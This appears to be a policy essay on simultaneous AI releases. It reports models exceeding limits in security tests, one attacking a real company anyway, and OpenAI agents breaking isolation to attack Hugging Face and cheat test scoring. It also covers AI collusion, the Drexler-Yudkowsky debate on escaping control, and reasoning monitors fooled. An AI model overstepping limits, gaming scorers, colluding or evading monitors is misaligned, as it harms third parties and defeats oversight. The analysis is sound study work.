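In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during security tests. These incidents may stem from the companies' use of the same tester rather than from a dangerous flaw shared by their models. *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI cases all occurred in tests by Irregular, a security company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's three incidents also occurred in Irregular's tests, and that Irregular attributed them to the same security issues.

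The tests asked models to break into a fictional company's simulated network. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that internet access was open by mistake and that the fictional company's name matched a real web address. Several models mistook the real site for part of the exercise. Irregular's customers had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally stop models from attacking anything.

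A shared faulty test explains these accidents better than coincidence does. The accidents were rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, but developers run many tests. Anthropic initially found three incidents, across six runs, among about 141,000 transcripts, or one run in 23,500. If each of four developers made 50,000 runs at that rate, each would have an 88% chance of at least one accident, and the chance that all four had one would be 60%. The figure of 50,000 runs is invented, but the example shows that accidents at four developers using the same faulty test are not four independent pieces of evidence about their models.

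The faulty test cannot fully explain the incidents, because a model could have noticed that it was on the real internet and stopped. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had also behaved badly, by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing the task recklessly. In a later simulation of the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time.

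The faulty test gave all of these models the same opportunity, but they behaved differently once they were outside, even when they came from the same developer. Sabin reports that Google's model stopped when it realised that it had reached real companies. One internal Anthropic model also stopped, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the incident. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, apparently assuming that the exercise allowed it.

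A separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute is better evidence of a tendency shared by different developers' models, because the institute deliberately gave the models internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's testing. OpenAI treats this case and the Irregular one as separate from its incident involving Hugging Face. The test's design may still have contributed to the events, since nobody had told the models how they could and could not use the internet.

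The most likely explanation is that one faulty test caused the run of incidents, and that similar training had left several models too ready to continue. The evidence for a shared training fault is much weaker than the evidence for the faulty test, because Anthropic has published by far the most detailed analysis of its models' behaviour, and its rivals might have found something different in theirs.

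In that analysis, Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught its three main incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was a simulation. A system that checks another by relying on its written reasoning can therefore make the same error, even if different companies built the two systems.

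Having several developers helped to uncover the problem. Irregular disabled the test after working on the issue with one customer, and it notified the other developers in late July. That was too late to prevent Google's incidents in May or one of Anthropic's in January, but a single repair then protected everyone who used the test.

Releasing systems on the same day would make it harder for developers to learn from flaws found in one another's systems. If developers release three months apart, and users find a serious flaw in the first system after two months, the second developer has a month to look for the same flaw before its own release. If they release together, every system may be in wide use with the flaw for those two months, leaving customers no sound alternative. A limited trial of each system before the common date would recover some of the benefit if developers shared what they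 found.

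## Whether AI systems from different developers would collude

Rival systems with no flaw in common could still fail to check each other if both gained from staying silent. Economists have long studied a similar problem called tacit collusion, in which competing companies sometimes keep prices high without discussing it. Each company watches what the others charge and expects them to retaliate if it charges less. AI systems might stay silent about one another's misconduct for a similar reason. Most experiments on collusion between AI systems place them in a simulated market.

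### When collusion can last

Suppose n companies sell the same product at the same cost, and customers buy from whichever is cheapest. If all of them charge the monopoly price, each gets an equal share of the monopoly profit M, or M/n per period. A company that charges slightly less takes every customer and gets almost all of M, but for only one period, because the others then cut their prices to cost and nobody profits again.

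Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now. Colluding forever is worth (M/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals M / (n(1 − δ)). Cheating is worth M. Colluding is therefore at least as good as cheating if:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For two companies to keep colluding, each must value next period's profit at least 0.5 times as much as this period's. The threshold is 0.75 for four companies and 0.9 for ten. Collusion gets harder with more companies because each gets a smaller share of the profit, while a company that cheats can take all of it. The formula doesn't account for the fact that a larger group also has more members to watch and more chances to disagree about the price.

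The companies can relax the condition by sharing the profit unequally. A company with discount factor δ will stay in the arrangement if its share is at least 1 − δ, so collusion can last whenever these minimum shares total at most 100%. Suppose three companies have a discount factor of 0.9 and a fourth has 0.6. The impatient fourth company would cheat if it got a quarter of the profit, but has no reason to if it gets 40% and the others get 20% each.

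The model assumes that everyone notices cheating at once, that the punishment never ends, that nobody knows when the market will close, and that a seller who cheats can take all the customers. When products differ, a seller gains less by undercutting the others. In the four-seller market that Lee (2026) uses in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, an experiment with AI sellers, the threshold is about 0.56 instead of 0.75.

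Collusion is much easier to sustain when software can change prices quickly. If companies value a profit one year away at 90% of the same profit today and can change prices only once a year, at most ten of them can collude. If they can change prices every day, the daily discount factor is about 0.9997, and the formula allows nearly 3,500. With four companies, one that cheated would then have to go unnoticed for about 2.7 years to profit from it. If AI systems interact quickly and can see what the others do, having four of them instead of two gives people very little extra protection.

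The condition shows when collusion can last, but not whether it will start. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) that the theory allows outcomes from near-competition to near-monopoly, without predicting which one a particular set of sellers will reach. Nobody knows what discount factor a language model has, or whether it has one.

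### The dispute over very capable systems

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from part of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argues that people can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems they do not trust. In his scheme, several systems would propose answers to a question, others would look for faults in the proposals, and people would decide. The systems would have different and often opposed objectives, few ways to communicate, and no memory of earlier questions. A deception could succeed only if every critic took part, because any one of them could expose it.

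Drexler lists conditions that make collusion harder. The table compares them with the conditions four commercial systems would probably face if their developers released them together.

| | What makes collusion harder | Four commercial systems released together |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Many | Four |
| Who has to take part | Everyone, because one report ends the plot | Perhaps only some of them |
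| Similarity | Different histories and opposed objectives | Different owners, but similar data and training |
| Communication | A few controlled channels | The open internet and shared customers |
| Repetition | Single decisions that others cannot observe | Repeated and often visible dealings |
| Shared knowledge | Little | Public documentation and news about every system |

Ordinary commercial use meets few of Drexler's conditions. His argument supports an arrangement in which somebody controls each system's inputs and actions. An auditor could set this up with systems released months apart.

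The AI critics Drexler proposes would expose faults because that is their task, and Brin would add rewards for doing so. If silence brings a self-interested system a gain of v in every period, and a report earns it a single reward, R, it will report only if R exceeds v / (1 − δ), where δ is its discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, the reward has to be more than 100 times the gain per period. People could probably offer a large enough reward if the systems were covering up small errors, but if they were covering up a plan to take control of the world, a share in the proceeds might be worth more to each system than anything people could credibly offer.

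A system that joins a conspiracy also risks another member reporting it first. If each system has an independent 20% chance of reporting, four systems would keep the secret 41% of the time and twenty would keep it only 1% of the time. But this again depends on the systems deciding independently. If similar training led them all to make the same decision, they would keep the secret 80% of the time, however many there were.

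Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks arrangements like Drexler's would fail against systems much smarter than people. If twenty such systems can all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, he expects them to find a way to cooperate, quite possibly one the designers did not think of. Each would need to understand the others' reasoning well enough to cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return, but they would not need similar goals. People could not join the bargain because they would not understand the systems well enough.

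Work on the prisoner's dilemma gives this some mathematical support. In the dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, a program can safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself. In 2014, a group that included Yudkowsky and Christiano showed that programs with different code can also cooperate, if each cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will.

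Frontier systems are very different from this setting. Their behaviour depends on a vast number of weights, nobody can prove much about what they will do, and developers keep the weights secret from rivals. Publishing the weights would end the secrecy but would not make such proofs feasible.

However, the systems may be able to cooperate without proof if they can predict each other accurately enough. Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each system, mutual betrayal is worth 1 to each, and betraying a cooperator is worth 5 to the betrayer and 0 to the cooperator. If the other system correctly predicts a system's choice with probability p and makes the choice it predicts, cooperating is worth 3p on average and betraying is worth p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating is better when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Two systems that could ask each other unlimited questions through a public interface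 might reach that accuracy in some situations, so keeping the weights secret is a weak safeguard on its own.

Giving the systems opposed goals would help prevent collusion only if the goals were almost exactly opposed. Suppose that two systems each value controlling the future at 1, and value control by people or by the other system at 0. Removing people and tossing a coin for control is then worth 0.5 to each system, while leaving people in charge is worth 0. The coin toss would be worth 0 only if each system valued the other's control at -1. Yudkowsky accepts that systems with perfectly opposed goals might not cooperate, but doubts that current training methods could produce them.

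He also objects that systems built to catch one another's deceptions must learn to reason about deception, and he would prefer an AI that never thinks about minds. This objection is somewhat weaker now because the general-purpose systems on sale already reason about people and other AI systems, so a developer would not avoid the danger by declining to use them as critics.

Drexler and Yudkowsky are closer than they may seem, since Yudkowsky concedes that people could probably keep relatively weak systems from cooperating. He doubts whether such systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler thinks they could, by helping people design and build strong defences in advance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much useful work people can get from AI before it becomes good enough at cooperating to escape control. Nobody has measured how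 much of this work the systems of 2026 can do, or how good they are at cooperating to escape control.

The loser of the coin toss might refuse to accept the result. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, suggested in 2019 that AIs might be able to enforce their bargains using few resources by merging. Two AIs could jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted combination of their goals, then hand it everything they control. Suppose that each controls half of the world's resources, and that a war would destroy 30% of them and give each an even chance of winning the rest. War is worth 35% of the resources to each on average, while a successor that gives both goals equal weight is worth about 50%. After the handover, neither AI would have the resources to betray the other. Human organisations cannot merge so completely, because the people in them keep their own interests.

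Dai's proposal requires AIs to have goals that somebody can write down and combine. Today's systems may not have such goals, since training shapes their behaviour without producing a list of what they want. Each AI would also have to verify that the successor had the agreed goals. Developers face the same problem when they check whether a system is aligned, and they have not solved it. If AIs solved it and shared the solution, people might be able to use it to check the AIs. Finally, the AIs would have to control the resources they handed over, but companies still own the computers that commercial systems run on.

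If these conditions were ever met, merging would supply the trust that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein found lacking when they ruled out bargaining. A balance among several systems could then end without a fight, leaving people to face a single system despite the policy.

### Experiments with the same AI on every side

Modern work on this subject began with much simpler software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much profit to expect from each price. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to cooperating. The same thing happened when costs or demand differed between sellers and when the number of sellers changed.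 Later studies found that the result depends on details such as how the programs explore. In the all-or-nothing market that Bichler and colleagues used, most standard learning programs ended up near the competitive price.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival sellers over 300 rounds. Each copy received past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for its own use in later rounds. The models were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with a rival, and were not told that the rival was also an AI.

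In this market the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually brings more sales, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway between the two. When the instructions only repeated that profit came first, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price. In February 2026, after two years of progress in AI, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the second set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, still above the competitive price.

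Fish and colleagues also tested why the prices stayed high. They rewound the simulation and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the model then charged substantially more. This is better evidence than the models' explanations alone because it shows that such notes affect the price.

Telling the models to prefer earlier profits to later ones made almost no difference. Theory can explain this, because two sellers can still collude if they value next period's profit at, say, 90% of this period's. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a much larger change in patience does have an effect. Most of the sellers in that study were copies of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Two sellers told to take a long view charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one of them considered only the short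 term, and to about zero when both did.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The theory predicts this fall, but not the rise from two sellers to three. Part of that rise may come from measuring prices against the competitive level, because adding sellers can widen the gap between the competitive price and the monopoly price. In Lee's market, the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% with four.

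Some other differences between sellers also disrupted collusion. Giving the two sellers unequal access to market data cut the price increase over the competitive level from 22% to 7%, and pairing a language model with a Q-learning program cut it to between 2% and 8%. But a larger and a smaller model together still raised prices by 21%, almost as much as two equal models, although they took longer to do so. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. A gap in strength between rival systems therefore does not seem to prevent collusion reliably.

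Companies can also collude by dividing up the market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which two sellers decided how much of each of two products to make over 50 rounds. It covered six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, always pairing a model with itself. In one run with GPT-4.1, each seller became the only producer of one product, and customers got about 73% of the benefit they would have had under competition. Each seller had a cost advantage in one product, so some specialisation made sense, but a similar split appeared when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. Neither seller returned to a product it had given up, though this would have been profitable in the short run.

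How a company sets up its AI may matter as much as which AI it uses. Bichler and colleagues found that models kept prices high against copies of themselves when they chose a price every round and saw a full record, including the rival's prices. Models moved towards the competitive price when they saw only a summary and chose, every 25 or 50 rounds, how often to charge each of several prices. This supports Drexler's claim that limited memory and observation make collusion harder. But the two set-ups differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

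### Experiments that mix developers

None of these experiments paired language models from different developers, which is the case that matters for simultaneous deployment. Three other studies did.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-product game with GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google and Grok-4 Fast from xAI. They scored each run from 0, for no sign of market division, to 4, for severe division. The three models averaged between 2.80 and 3.20 when they played against themselves, and the three mixed pairs averaged between 2.93 and 3.60. These small differences may be due to chance, since each pair had only 15 runs and scores typically varied by about a point. The study gives no reason to think that two sellers stop dividing a market because their models come from different companies.

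*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) mixed sellers running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with sellers running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a market where buyers and sellers both propose prices. The mixed group earned the highest total profit of any seller group, but prices settled just below the competitive level, so this is hard to count as collusion against the buyers.

Lee's experiment comes closest to the situation the policy would create. Each market had four sellers. Lee used the cheapest models from four developers, with reasoning off or at the lowest setting: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee tested each model alone, every pair and all four together, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. Lee scored the sellers' profits over the last 50 rounds on a scale where 0 is the competitive level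 and 1 is what a monopolist would earn.

| Models in the market | Average score | Runs near the monopoly profit, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 17 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 16 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 5 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 4 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 19 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 6 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 5 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 6 |
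| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 4 |
| All four | 0.02 | 3 |

The market with all four models scored 0.02, compared with an average of 0.40 for the four single-model markets. The average price was 1.41, slightly above the competitive price of 1.33 and well below the monopoly price of 2.05. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that systems from several developers will keep one another from misbehaving.

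This result is less encouraging than it looks, because only half of the 20 runs ended near the competitive profit, while seven showed partial collusion and three came close to monopoly. The difference from the single-model markets remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons under some statistical tests but not others. Mixing two developers' models did not reliably reduce collusion. Gemini and Claude together scored higher than either did alone, and the average across all the mixed markets was 0.31, not significantly different from 0.40.

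GPT-5 nano also contributed a lot to the low score because it kept changing its prices. Prices became stable in only 11 of the 100 runs that included it, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it. When all four sellers used it, the average price was 2.62, so high that many customers bought nothing, which suggests that its low profits did not come from hard competition. One erratic model may therefore have broken up the collusion, with diversity playing little part. Lee did not test a four-developer market without GPT-5 nano, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. GPT-5.2 kept prices well above the competitive level in Fish and colleagues' experiment, so a market of stronger models might not be disrupted in this way.

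Prices also stayed high with very little retaliation, which is odd because in the theory, fear of retaliation keeps them high. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, before either had seen anything of its rivals. Both lowered their prices over about 30 rounds and then nearly stopped changing them. When a rival undercut them after that, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. DeepSeek took some advantage of this in the market it shared with Gemini, where it charged six cents less on average and earned considerably more.

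Much of what Lee measured may therefore be inertia. Models that reason more carefully might undercut a passive rival, which would bring prices down. They might equally leave prices alone for the long-run benefit. Experiments with cheap models at their lowest reasoning settings cannot show which effect would be stronger in frontier systems.

Evidence from real markets so far concerns simpler software. Lee cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after two local rivals both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This is consistent with both rivals' software learning not to compete, though the research does not show what language models from different developers would do.

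### Collusion against customers and against owners

In the pricing experiments, each company told its AI to maximise profit, so the models were serving their owners when they did so at customers' expense. The policy instead requires models to report misconduct by rival systems. A model that hid such misconduct would be working against its own owner, who presumably wants to know, and it would gain nothing from doing so unless it had some goal of its own. The experiments therefore show that models can settle into mutually profitable behaviour without an agreement, but they may overstate how readily models would do so when checking each other.

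Studies of collusion in markets could also understate the danger, because market collusion is easier to detect. Prices are public, and an economist can calculate what competition would produce. There is no comparable figure for how many faults an honest AI checker should report, so a checker that concealed faults could appear to have found none. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research in which AI agents hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and researchers have begun to study whether models will protect other models from their developers.

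Telling models not to collude has given mixed results. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a written ban to the instructions, the average score fell only from 3.10 to 3.02, and GPT-5 Mini's score against itself rose from 2.93 to 3.60. But Keppo and colleagues found that the same model did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion when it was setting prices. A ban that works in one setting may fail in another, so developers would have to test it wherever they meant to rely on it.

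Monitoring and fines worked much better. When a separate program watched the market and penalised signs of market division, the average score fell to 1.82, and the share of severe cases fell from 50% to under 6%. The reductions held for the mixed pairs as well as for models playing against themselves. The program issued 427 fines in 90 runs and suspended a seller 12 times.

This method would be harder to apply to frontier systems that check each other. The program fined sellers partly for the same patterns that determined the score, so they had a direct incentive to improve it. The models also had reason to avoid fines because they had instructions to make money. A fine might not deter a system with hidden goals, and the monitoring program would have no public record of output to show that systems were colluding to hide each other's faults. One alternative would be to plant known faults in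 one system and count how often the others report them, but systems that recognised the test could report the planted faults and hide the real ones.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of AI agents acting together against their developer's wishes occurred during a July 2026 cybersecurity test at OpenAI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how to cheat the test's automatic scoring, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

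METR's account is probably right in outline, but its details are uncertain. Two METR employees and one Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text.

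All of the agents were OpenAI's, so the incident does not show that systems from rival developers would collude. The agents ran on a few closely related models and faced the same kind of test, and a way to fool the scorer would have helped many of them at once. Systems from competing companies might have less in common and less to gain from helping one another.

The incident weakens two of the safeguards on Drexler's list. Large numbers did not prevent cooperation, because the attack did not need everyone. It went ahead even though about 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack. Restricted communication did not prevent it either, because the agents got around the isolation OpenAI intended. Systems that inspect one another's work would need some connection by design, which would make cooperation easier to start than it was for these agents. No rival developer's system had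 access to the messages, so the incident does not show whether one would have reported them, ignored them or joined in.

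## How a shared release date changes the race between developers

Under a common release date, a developer that finishes early has to hold back a system it could already be selling. It loses some income by waiting, and much more if a rival breaks the agreement and releases first. The shared date may reduce the pressure to race or only shift the competition elsewhere, depending on what developers gain by being early and what they know about one another.

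### Why neither developer wants to wait alone

Suppose that two developers can each wait or rush. The numbers are invented, and show what each outcome is worth to each developer.

| | Second developer waits | Second developer rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First developer waits | 3 for each | 1 for the first, 4 for the second |
| First developer rushes | 4 for the first, 1 for the second | 2 for each |

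This is another prisoner's dilemma. If the rival waits, a developer gets 4 by rushing and 3 by waiting. If the rival rushes, the developer gets 2 by rushing and 1 by waiting. Rushing is better by 1 in both cases, so both developers rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

A penalty for early release can make waiting better than rushing. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer that rushes gets 2.5 if its rival waits and 0.5 if its rival rushes, less in each case than it would get by waiting. Any penalty above 1 has this effect. If the developer expects only a 50% chance of being penalized, the penalty has to be above 2. If rushing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, even a certain penalty would have to be above 7. Developers that expect to compete repeatedly may not need an outside penalty, for the same reason that competing companies can keep prices high without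 one.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" this summer, a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accept that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

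The dilemma may be milder than this. If a developer feared a careless release enough, it might value rushing alone at only 2.5. It would then prefer to wait as long as it trusted its rival to wait too, and an agreement would need reliable information about the rival more than penalties. The petition fits either version, because waiting together is better than rushing together in both.

### How close competition affects safety

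In the best-known model of an AI race, developers give up safety to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

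A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so if µ is 2, a team that does so makes up half the skill gap between the most and least skilled teams possible.

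The table applies the paper's formulas to an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 60% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 61% |

The race here becomes more dangerous with more teams, and also when teams know more about the teams' capabilities, including their own. A team that knows nothing about its position weighs a sure loss of safety against a small gain in its chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts precautions until the runner-up would no longer benefit from cutting its own to overtake. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one that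 is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2.

Both findings have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the chance of disaster, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if everyone's capability is public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

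If its assumptions hold, the model is a strong argument against simultaneous deployment, which needs several developers with similar capabilities who know enough about one another to confirm the similarity. In the model, a team that is tied for the lead and has full information about its rivals takes no precautions. But the model assumes that the first AI determines the outcome and that nobody can stop a team from finishing early. An agreement that developers actually keep would remove the reason for cutting precautions, because nobody could win by releasing first. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to avoid the race to the bottom.

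In the model, an agreement that is likely to break down near the end may be worse than none. Suppose the leader starts 0.8 ahead, the others catch up to within 0.2 while everyone waits, and the agreement then collapses. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%, compared with 20% if the race had gone ahead without an agreement.

Developers could also limit what they learn about one another. In the model, the danger comes from knowing other teams' capabilities, whereas an agreement mainly requires knowing whether they comply. An independent inspector could examine every system and tell each developer only whether the others had kept to the rules. Complete secrecy would be a mistake because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it can undermine the trust that an agreement needs. They favor reducing enmity by having teams share technology or merge projects. With four fully informed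 teams, halving the enmity in the table would cut the chance of disaster from 61% to 39%.

### Standards, delays and fixed dates

Qi models the choice of when to release, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. Two firms start developing at the same time. Their systems keep improving, but at a slowing rate, and better systems do less harm. The first firm to release gets a larger market share (70% in the main example), while firms that release together get half each. If both planned to release on the same day, each could raise its share from 50% to 70% by releasing slightly earlier, so the planned date keeps getting earlier.

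A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40 (in arbitrary units), when the gain from further improvement no longer makes up for the income lost by waiting. Qi finds that competition brings the release forward to 0.38, while the best time for society is 2.64. The table compares Qi's four remedies. The quality figures follow from the paper's formula, and welfare is the value of the systems minus the harm they do.

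| Rule | Release time | Quality, as a share of the maximum | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 32% | −0.587 |
| Mandatory delay of 0.19 after announcement | 0.38 | 17% | −1.144 |
| Tax equal to the harm done | 0.78 | 54% | 0.109 |
| Credible promises to wait | 2.40 | 91% | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.705 |

The minimum standard works best because a firm cannot release its system until it meets the standard, however much the firm hurries. Once both systems meet it, neither firm gains by waiting longer. The tax makes firms account for the harm they cause but leaves the bonus for being first, so they still release too early.

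Qi claims that a mandatory delay makes matters worse. Under this rule, a firm announces that its system is finished, stops developing it, and releases it after a fixed wait. Since the order of announcements decides who is first to market, the firms race to announce. Qi concludes that they announce at time 0.19, earlier by the full length of the delay, and still release at time 0.38, but with a much worse system.

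This does not follow from Qi's equations. A delay postpones both firms' income equally, so it reduces every payoff by the same proportion and leaves the best time to announce at 0.38. The proof in the paper's appendix reaches the same condition but then wrongly subtracts the delay. When the model is solved correctly, the firms announce at 0.38 and release at 0.57, with the same quality as before.

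The effect of a delay between announcement and release depends on whether development stops at the announcement. If firms can keep developing, only the release date matters to them, so they would announce 0.19 earlier, keep working, and release the same system at the same time as they would have without the rule. The earlier announcement would do no harm. The delay would improve quality only if it were longer than the time firms would otherwise have taken to release, whereas Qi expects it to improve quality if development can continue.

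The result without any rule also needs correcting. A firm that shares the market at 0.38 earns about 0.15, but it would earn 0.21 by letting its rival release first and following at 2.40. The model therefore implies one early release and one late one, which would put welfare at about 0.06, and the minimum standard still comes out best.

When developers must freeze their systems for review before a common release date, the delay can lower quality. If every developer releases on 1 September after a 60-day review of the finished system, all must stop work by 3 July. They can avoid the loss by agreeing on a date 60 days later. The loss may also be small if the date is late enough for improvement to have slowed. In Qi's example, freezing the system 0.19 before a common date of 2.64 lowers its quality only from 93% to 91%.

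Qi advises governments to regulate quality instead of timing, but acknowledges that in the basic model a minimum standard is equivalent to a minimum development time, because both firms start together and improve at the same rate. A fixed date of 2.64 would therefore work as well as the standard. Firms cannot bring this date forward by announcing early, as they can with Qi's mandatory delay. The pair of credible promises is the closest match to a voluntary common date, and it achieves nearly all of the benefit.

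However, the promises have to be credible, which means others must be able to see a breach and punish it. Qi's example of a failed promise is Anthropic's commitment to pause or delay new models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, and Kaplan explained that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on. That reasoning counts against one company waiting alone, and it is a fair argument for an agreement that also binds its rivals.

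Standards also have practical problems. Someone has to define what counts as good enough, and Qi notes that the European Union's technical standards for AI have repeatedly run late. A vague standard may just delay firms. Qi also assumes that a better system is always safer. That may be true of a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but a system that is better at hacking may be more dangerous. A minimum standard for frontier systems would have to measure safety separately from capability, since waiting improves both.

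### How the race changes under a common date

Developers would have nothing to gain from being first, so they would have more time to test their systems. Qi finds that competition shortens staged releases, in which a firm offers its system to a few users and learns about the risks before offering it to everyone. A common date could let firms run longer staged releases again, provided the agreement allowed limited trials beforehand.

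With a shared release date, developers would still compete to have the best system on the day, because journalists and customers would compare all of them at once. A developer with ten weeks left could spend them on safety tests or on making its system more capable, and making it more capable might well bring in more customers. The race would then continue inside the companies, where outsiders can see less of it. A capability ceiling would weaken this incentive, because gains beyond the ceiling could not go into the released system.

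A shared date could also rush the slowest developer. In Qi's model, a slower firm whose rival has already released faces no further threat and takes the time it wants. If it develops half as fast as the leader, it would release at time 3.58 with a quality of 83%. With a common date of 2.64, it would release at 73%, and by the paper's formula its system would do about 2.6 times as much harm. Missing the date could hurt the firm even more if customers took this as a sign that it had dropped out.

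A late developer could be allowed to release whenever it is ready, but then the releases would no longer be simultaneous. Alternatively, everyone could wait until the slowest system meets the standard, which in this example happens at 5.28, twice as long as the leader needs. A leader would be unlikely to accept that unless it could exclude developers that are too far behind, and a slow developer could use its veto to hold up everyone else.

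A long wait gives other developers time to catch up. A developer eight months behind has little chance in an ordinary race, but if the leader waits six months, that developer is only two months away from a comparable system and may decide to join. This is the policy's aim, and it makes investing in getting ahead less profitable, which should slow the race a little. It also means more competitors if the agreement fails. If the first firm always gets 70% of the market and the others divide the rest, the first release under Qi's formula moves forward from 0.38 with two firms to 0.17 with three and 0.11 with four.

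A developer outside the agreement has the market to itself until the common date. Whether this makes it hurry depends on how many other developers are also outside the agreement. In Qi's model, a single outsider that knew everyone else would wait until 2.64 could release a good system at 2.40 without rushing and still get the first firm's share of the market. Two outsiders would race each other much as they would without an agreement.

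Members' promises become harder to keep once an outsider has released a system. In the payoff example, a member whose rival has rushed gets 2 by rushing and 1 by waiting. A large enough penalty would still keep it waiting, but few governments would want to fine a company for responding to a competitor, especially a Chinese one. The agreement would probably need a clause freeing its members if an outsider launched a comparable system. Members that wanted to leave early would then have a reason to exaggerate how good the outsider's system was.

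### Shared dates in practice

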